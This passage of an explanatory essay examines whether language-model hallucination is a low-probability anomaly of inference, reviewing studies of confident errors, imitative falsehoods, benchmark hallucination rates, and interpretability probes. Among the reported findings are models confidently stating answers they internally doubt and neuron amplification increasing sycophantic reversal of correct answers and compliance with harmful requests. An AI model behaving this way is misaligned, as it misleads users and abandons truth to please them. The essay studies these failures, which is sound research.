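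They then asked the same question after one of two introductions. In the first, the speaker has a big school project and wants help with the tricky parts. The second describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model's greedy answer was now wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
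- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's
- semantic entropy

The first two can differ. A token with probability 0.5 has a gap of 0.05 if the next most likely token has probability 0.45, but a gap of 0.49 if the next most likely has 0.01.

Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with the school-project introduction, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20 per cent of the hallucinations exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20 per cent of the hallucinations had a probability of 0.9 or more.

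These errors are a sizeable share of the hallucinations but a small share of all answers. The Mistral-7B test produced 691 hallucinations and 18,916 correct answers, and the certain errors made up about 0.7 per cent of the total. They recurred more often than chance would explain. Of the questions that produced a certain error after at least one of the two introductions, 28 per cent did so after both, compared with 5 per cent for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

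Some of the errors may be correct answers that differ from the reference. For the question of who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the answer labeled a hallucination is Molly Parker, who played the same character in the 2018 remake. The acid example is a clearer case, because an instruction-tuned Llama model first gave the correct answer, hydrogen chloride, then switched to hydrogen gas after the school-project introduction.

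The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used a wider range of introductions and found that even a request for accuracy could trigger an error. When told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Models gave wrong answers to between 3.7 and 13.9 per cent of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction.

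With realistic introductions, models made between 9 and 43 per cent of these errors with high certainty. When certainty was measured by token probability, Mistral-7B made such high-certainty errors on roughly 1 per cent of the known questions in TriviaQA and 4 per cent in Natural Questions.

To test whether the models had the knowledge, the experimenters used steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal activations to push it towards truthful answers. Steering corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown ones. This supports the distinction, although most of the errors on known questions remained.

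They also measured what share of the high-certainty errors various remedies would prevent. Prompts that asked the model to reflect prevented the fewest, followed by methods that abstain when the model seems uncertain. The uncertainty methods did poorly partly because the test includes only errors made with high certainty. Probes, classifiers that read a network's internal activations, did better. Including more high-certainty errors in a probe's training data improved the result by a few percentage points. The activations therefore contain some information about these errors that is missing from the output probabilities.

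### Falsehoods that people repeat

A model can also assign high probability to a falsehood that appears often in its training text. Suppose half the texts that give the year a bridge was built are right. If the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong years, a model that matches these frequencies gives the right year a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05. But if all the wrong texts copy the same wrong year from one guidebook, that year also gets 0.5, and a few more copies make it the most probable answer.

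*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses this arithmetic to warn that an experiment can make a model look more truthful just by giving the errors more forms. The same arithmetic helps explain why false statements are often improbable. People tend to make different mistakes, so each one is rare, except for misconceptions, where the same mistake is repeated many times.

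*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) called such errors imitative falsehoods and defined them as false answers with high likelihood under the training distribution. This is almost the opposite of Minhyeok Lee's definition. Its 817 questions were written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception. With greedy decoding, the best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant.

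Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In a multiple-choice version that compared the likelihoods models assigned to true and false reference answers, no model did significantly better than guessing.

The 58 per cent does not show how often misconceptions mislead a model in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues chose just over half of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The wording of the reference answers also matters. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Its AUROC on these answers was 0.311, so it scored the misconception higher more than two-thirds of the time. But the true answers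 are longer and more cautious than the false ones, so the classifier may have been responding to style. Their extra length would also lower their sequence probability in the multiple-choice test.

More recent experiments support the link with repetition. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on large numbers of false documents. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. A falsehood can determine most of a model's direct answers without influencing other tasks as strongly.

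In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved throughout its training. They showed each copy some obviously true and obviously false claims, then compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" for common misconceptions and surprising truths. As pretraining continued, the model's accuracy at telling what is true from what sounds true rose and fell abruptly instead of improving steadily, while its performance on ordinary tests stayed stable.

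Common associations can also lead models to false answers that nobody believes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates were 3.6 per cent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek.

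In a second test, models had to use a decisive fact to choose between two similar scientists. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues prove that a more frequent association can make the wrong answer more probable than the right one. Their proof assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations, so it describes the failure more than it explains it. The experiments also recorded only answers, not token probabilities.

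Some evidence suggests that current commercial models also have misplaced confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to match three answers to writers of different ages. Three of the models, including Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4, scored near or below chance, yet their average stated confidence was between 73 and 88 per cent. This was a small case study, and stated confidence can differ from token probability.

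### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's ordinary probabilities do not reveal its confident errors, training might teach it to recognise them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, tried this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The model had to predict its accuracy before answering. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option, and compared it with consistency:

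$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

Here *H* is the entropy over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all its probability on one of them.

Before training, models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from the training set. The trained models' confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training questions, but it followed consistency more closely than accuracy on science and medicine, where the held-out topics were less familiar. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

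Suppose a question offers four possible years for the bridge's opening, and the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.24 bits out of a possible 2, so the consistency is 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the bridge opened in 1931 and 0.01 if it opened in 1932. The consistency is 0.88 either way, so a model whose confidence follows consistency is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

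On medical questions, Qwen's predicted accuracy never fell below 25 per cent, the level of chance, although its actual accuracy was close to zero on many of them because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Yax and colleagues suggest that models track accuracy by learning how well they do on particular kinds of question, which is little help with unfamiliar ones.

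They conclude that highly consistent errors may not be detectable from inside a model. This may be too pessimistic. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors where a model's greedy answer and all fifteen samples had the same meaning. A probe trained on the model's activations detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, or 0.69 to 0.79 when it was trained on a different set of questions. Both ranges are well above chance, though below the probe's scores on errors that changed between samples.

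Adding the activations of a second model raised the scores further, because models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. A second model would probably help less with popular misconceptions, which many models learn from similar text.

Limited memory can cause confident errors, as can ignorance and repetition. Guo and Li's theorem on limited memory predicts that some falsehoods will score as high as facts even if those falsehoods appear in no training text.

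### Truths that models find improbable

True statements can be improbable because they contain rare names, like Hexham in the warehouse fire example, or because they are surprising. A day on Mercury, from one sunrise to the next, lasts longer than a year there. Wen and colleagues used this claim as a test because it sounds false.

A familiar truth can also be improbable in a particular wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and so little to "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" is more probable. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S.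 of A." a lower one.

Their correction ranks the options by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This helps "whirlpool bath", which is improbable mainly because the wording is rare. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on an easier set.

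Competing wordings cannot always change the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the probability that synonyms take from the listed options:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell}\left(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\right)$$

where $G_\ell$ is the set of all wordings of option ℓ, including ℓ itself. If the two likeliest options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and all unlisted strings together have 0.05, moving that 0.05 to the second option would not put it ahead. The problem is also smaller when a model writes its own answer, because "USA" and "United States" are both correct. Each wording may be improbable, but a true answer is still likely.

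It is harder to say how often a model is unsure of a correct answer. The knowledge test in *HACK* gives one rough measure. Of the questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts, it also gave at least one wrong answer to about 5 per cent in TriviaQA and 13 per cent in Natural Questions. This probably understates the uncertainty, because sampling at temperature 0.5 favours the likeliest answer. If the right answer has probability 0.8 and a single rival has 0.2, five samples at that temperature will still all be correct 74 per cent of the time.

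In image captions, fewer than half of the verbs in Xiao and Wang's highest-entropy group were hallucinations.

### Three ways to defend the account

In the Mistral test, a threshold high enough to cover the most confident errors would also cover correct answers with the same or lower probabilities. Even a threshold of 0.5 could mislabel many correct answers, because they far outnumber the errors. That threshold puts about 550 of the 691 errors on the improbable side. If it also put one correct answer in ten there, it would label about 1,890 true answers as hallucinations, more than three times the number of errors it caught.

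The best threshold also differs between models, and Simhi and colleagues found it by checking which answers were correct. Under this method, truth determines what counts as a hallucination, and probability only helps to predict it.

Another defence is to measure certainty over meanings, for instance with semantic entropy. This handles "U.S. of A.", because it adds up the probabilities of all the names for the country. But it means giving up the claim that a hallucination consists of low-probability tokens, and it does not remove the confident errors. In the *HACK* experiments by Simhi and colleagues, switching from token probability to semantic entropy lowered the share of confident errors for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions from 40 to 20 per cent. For the instruction-tuned version, the share was 29 per cent with token probability and 31 per cent with semantic entropy.

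Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that changed between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that did not. The low scores follow largely from how they chose the errors. A wrong answer that never changes has a semantic entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary, so the errors can have lower entropy than the correct answers. The selection affected average token log-probability less directly, but that measure also did poorly on the repeated errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

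The most defensible version restricts the account to confabulations, which Farquhar and colleagues define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The link with uncertainty then holds almost by definition, because an answer that changes from one sample to the next cannot have nearly all the probability. Adopting this version means accepting that low probability does not explain hallucination in general, and it leaves out the acid answer and the broken mirror. Variation between samples is still not a sign of falsehood, as the fire triangle question illustrates.

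The errors it leaves out may become a larger share of the total as models improve. In tests of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer changing errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

Whether an error counts as repeated or as a confabulation also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. At temperature 0.5, all fifteen samples will be wrong 83 per cent of the time, so the error will usually count as repeated. At temperature 1, this happens only 21 per cent of the time, so it will usually count as a confabulation.

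## Whether hallucination is an anomaly of inference

The account of hallucination as low-probability text suggests a remedy. If false statements come from moments of uncertainty, a system could watch for those moments and step in, without retraining the model. The argument has four steps:

1. Training gives the model a sound distribution, in which the facts it has learned are probable.
2. Errors enter at inference, the stage when the trained model produces text, because the model has to output something even when it is uncertain.
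3. These events are rare and leave a recognisable trace, such as a low token probability.
4. A system can therefore catch and treat them while the model is writing.

Minhyeok Lee's paper takes the first step by assuming that training has already minimised the loss. A reader's comment on *Specifying hallucinations*, an Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the middle steps by claiming that factual sentences have more likely tokens and lower entropy, while hallucinations come from flat distributions and vary between attempts. The lower bounds on errors after pretraining weaken the first step, because they apply to models whose distributions fit real text well.

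The argument treats hallucination as an anomaly, but that word can mean that an event is statistically rare, that it lies outside the training distribution, or that it is a malfunction. An event can be an anomaly in one of these senses and not in the others. Five sixes in a row are rare, even when the die is fair and nothing is wrong with it. A clock that always runs ten minutes slow is faulty, but its error is not rare. A model can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text.

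### How often current models hallucinate

The most detailed recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model gets right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

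The test also has a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, had the best accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, these figures imply the following, with small rounding errors:

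| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable answered somewhat more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. These were a minority of all its answers, but when it could not answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than none. Whether hallucination counts as rare therefore depends on which questions are counted.

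Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, so it answered at most 4 per cent of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's gain on a broader index of ability to fewer hallucinations. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists much higher rates for other models on an earlier version of the test: 28 per cent for GLM-5.2, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8, 48 for Claude Fable 5, 86 for GPT-5.5 and 94 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This wide range suggests that the rate depends heavily on how readily a model answers when it lacks the knowledge, a tendency that developers can change.

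Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without access to documents or the web, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation, reports that an earlier model in the series, Mythos Preview, answered 60.1 per cent of a set of hard, human-written questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong.

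These tests use difficult questions, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Version 1.1 of the Omniscience test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The best scores have still risen a long way since the first version came out in November 2025, when leading models gave right answers only marginally more often than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

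Errors on easy questions fit the idea of a rare slip better. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The top score was 92.4 per cent. A tiny slip rate can produce a score like this, because a model that gets a question wrong once in a thousand attempts has only a 90 per cent chance of getting it right a hundred times in a row. But a model that never slips on most questions and always fails on a few could get the same score, and its errors would not be the occasional accidents that the anomaly argument describes.

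Rarity also does not identify the cause of an error. In the earlier example, the model gives the right capital a probability of 0.98, so it names the wrong city once in fifty samples on average. That error is rare, but it occurs as often as the learned distribution predicts. Among the failures that researchers have studied in detail, translations fully detached from their source come closest to being both rare and recognisable.

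### Outside the training distribution

Lambert's essay describes a model as hallucinating when it picks a token "really far away from the training distribution". Lambert asks what should count as far away, and notes that people usually decide by checking whether the statement is true. One of the essay's examples is a model that gives 2008 as the year of Barack Obama's inauguration, which was in 2009.

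That example counts against the definition. Obama won the presidency in 2008, so the year and the name appear together in many texts. The wrong answer is therefore close to the training distribution, which is probably why a model would give it. Popular misconceptions are even closer, because the training text contains the false statements themselves.

Perhaps the question is anomalous, rather than the answer. Unfamiliar input can cause hallucinations. Wang and Sennrich's medical translation system, for instance, hallucinated far more often on other kinds of text than on medical text. A question about a drug that does not exist is also unlike most of a model's training data, and many models generate a made-up answer.

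A model can hallucinate even when its input is familiar, since Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination applies even when new text comes from the same distribution as the training documents. A question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as thousands of questions in the training text, and only the answer is missing, so a test for unusual wording or subject matter would not flag the question.

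Unfamiliar input is also not sufficient for hallucination. Almost every long sentence is new, and so are many correct calculations. To identify the unfamiliar inputs that lead to hallucination, one would have to ask whether the training text determines the answer, which is a question more about knowledge than about distance from the data.

### One process or two

Critics object most directly to the third meaning, malfunction. They argue that a model produces true and false statements in the same way, so nothing has malfunctioned when a statement is false.

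Lambert's Interconnects essay also supports this view, calling hallucinations "real and clearly defined computations". Sampling uses pseudo-random numbers generated from a chosen value, the seed, so running the program again with the same seed and setup produces the same false sentence. Andrej Karpathy went further in 2023, remarking that hallucination is in a sense all that language models do. He described them as always dreaming, and said people complain only when a dream is factually wrong.

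The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater make a related argument in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They borrow Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. They apply the term to language models because the models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", which would make a true answer as accidental as a false one.

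The same layers and the same softmax produce every token, and the pretraining loss does not measure whether a text is true. But calling a model's correct answers accidental goes too far. A model that answers 68 per cent of hard factual questions correctly does so because training has stored a great deal of information about the world in its parameters. Training with this loss can still produce a model whose answers depend on the facts, as long as the training text depends on them too.

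Hallucination could still be a malfunction even if the same process produces true and false statements. A slow clock obeys the same mechanics as an accurate one, but it is faulty because one of its parts doesn't run at the rate it was designed to. Whether hallucination is a similar fault depends on whether the network has a part that normally prevents false answers, and whether that part fails when the model hallucinates.

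Some researchers describe hallucination as a failure in a broader sense. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) attributes it to the basic design of the transformer rather than to its training data, and tries to find a "point of no return" for each error. But a weakness in the design is present in every run, including those that produce true answers, so it would make hallucination a predictable defect of the architecture rather than an occasional breakdown.

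### Familiar names and default refusals

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something like a mechanism for preventing hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They divided the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and traced how these features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces an answer.

One group of features pushes the model towards saying that it cannot answer. These features are active by default whenever a user addresses the chatbot, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features linked to well-known people and topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the suppression worked and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer.

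The researchers then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question weakened the refusal, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes led to a response that suggested uncertainty. These effects show that the features influence whether the model answers, which a correlation alone would not show.

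The researchers also studied a hallucination that occurred without their intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model refused when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Apparently Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model had not learned the title of a paper he wrote.

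This is the best case for calling a hallucination a malfunction, because a mechanism that normally blocks guesses failed to block one. But the evidence covers only a few prompts, and some changes did not have the expected effect. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

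Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues' *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had earlier found similar signals in three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set, to look for directions that separate known items from unknown ones.

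In all four categories, some directions were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones. A small change to a name could change which direction responded. The "known" direction responded to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" direction to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by asking 100 questions about unknown items and counting refusals while adding one direction to the activations. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals in Gemma 2 2B to almost 100 per cent. Removing that direction from the network's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma and the Llama model showed similar but weaker effects.

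The directions also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name attend to it more when the name is familiar. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced that attention even for familiar names. The model therefore seems to process familiar and unfamiliar names differently well before it produces an answer, contrary to the strongest form of the single-process view.

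A model may recognise a name without knowing the fact, as with Karpathy's paper. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded refusals and looked for signs of error in the activations just before the answer began. The best direction in Gemma 2B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. Part of the risk of error is therefore detectable before the model chooses the first token of its answer, so decoding cannot be the only source of that risk.

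A model's text does not always reflect its internal signs of doubt. When asked whether they were sure they knew an item, the Gemma models leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown items. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Whether a hallucination is a malfunction depends on what the model is for. As a base model, with no chatbot format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction, because a sentence that opens this way normally continues with a sport. Post-training teaches the model to hold back such guesses. When the finished chatbot hallucinates, post-training has failed to stop the guess, but the model is still predicting text as it learned to in pretraining.

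### Hallucination-associated neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference in individual neurons. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions at temperature 1, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. To exclude answers that were right or wrong by chance, they discarded questions with mixed results, such as nine right answers and one wrong.

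For each neuron they measured its share of the layer's output at the tokens that state the answer:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the layer's whole output, a list of numbers, $h^{(j)}$ is the part that comes from neuron *j*, and the double bars denote length. They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to ignore most neurons. They used the name H-Neurons for those that counted towards "false", which made up fewer than one neuron in a thousand in all six models tested.

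The table compares the classifier with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test sets contained equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The last two columns are for questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap".

| Model | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | Invented, random | Invented, H-Neurons |
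|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The chosen neurons usually carried much more information than random ones. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception on invented things, where the classifier did worse than guessing.

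A model can get a question wrong every time without being certain of its answer. If it guessed a person's birthday at random ten times, it would be wrong every time in 97 per cent of cases, usually giving several different dates. Gao and colleagues did not separate repeated wrong answers from changing ones, so the H-Neurons may reflect guessing, or unfamiliar questions, more than falsehood as such.

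Next they multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models were running. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed misleading information in the prompt, gave up a right answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, although not at every step, and small models changed more than large ones.

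Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this reading, inventing an answer is one way of complying with a question. The experiment supports a causal link between the neurons and compliance, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary factual errors because none of the four tests measured them. Gao and colleagues also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

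The classifiers also separated true from false answers well above chance in the base versions of the models, with an AUROC of more than 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most models, post-training had changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons. Whatever these neurons do, the models learned it in pretraining, and it is present in every conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that hallucination first arises at inference, even though the neurons' activity at inference helps to detect it.

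### Stepping in while the model writes

Efforts to correct hallucinations during generation began with token probabilities. In 2023, Varshney and colleagues had a model write one sentence at a time and used its probabilities to pick out doubtful names and facts. The system turned each into a question, searched the web for the answer and corrected the sentence before the model wrote the next one. They reported that the hallucination rate in articles by GPT-3.5 fell from 47.5 to 14.5 per cent.

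FLARE, a method also from 2023, uses low probability to decide when to retrieve documents. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token falls below a probability threshold, the system searches for relevant text and has the model rewrite the sentence. This avoids searches when the model is confident, but it also leaves confident errors uncorrected, such as those Simhi and colleagues found.

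Both methods use the probability only to locate possible errors and take the correction from outside the model, as one would expect if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the right fact had been in the model's distribution and an unlucky sample had missed it, sampling again would often have been enough.

More recent detectors read the model's activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models give long, detailed answers to thousands of prompts, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name or date as supported or not. The simplest probe takes the activations $h_i$ at token *i* and calculates

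$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The number $p_i$ estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented item. Each item gets the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains a small set of weights added to the network.

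These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did much better than either uncertainty measure on long answers, including medical ones that were not in their training data. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on names, dates and similar items.

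The probes still make many mistakes. When its threshold was set to flag 10 per cent of the genuine items in long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72 per cent of the invented ones. At those rates, in an answer with 45 genuine items and 5 invented ones, it would flag four or five of the genuine items and three or four of the invented ones. The labels were imperfect too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 per cent. In Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged items.

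Obeso and colleagues then used a probe to interrupt the model as it answered SimpleQA's short factual questions. As soon as any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucination also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

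Their results support the claim that hallucinations leave a trace, and the trace is clearer in the activations than in the token probabilities. They also support the fourth step of the anomaly argument, since a system can act on the trace in time. But a detectable error need not be a malfunction. A doctor can detect short sight, for example, even though the eye's lens bends light in the usual way.

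In one experiment, Obeso and colleagues took a probe trained on one model and had that model read answers written by another. The probe's AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. It should have fallen much further if the probe had been detecting a fault in the process of writing, because the model it was attached to had not written the text. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the knowledge to check what large ones write. The probes therefore seem to detect mostly that a name or date does not fit what the reading model has learned, regardless of who wrote the text.
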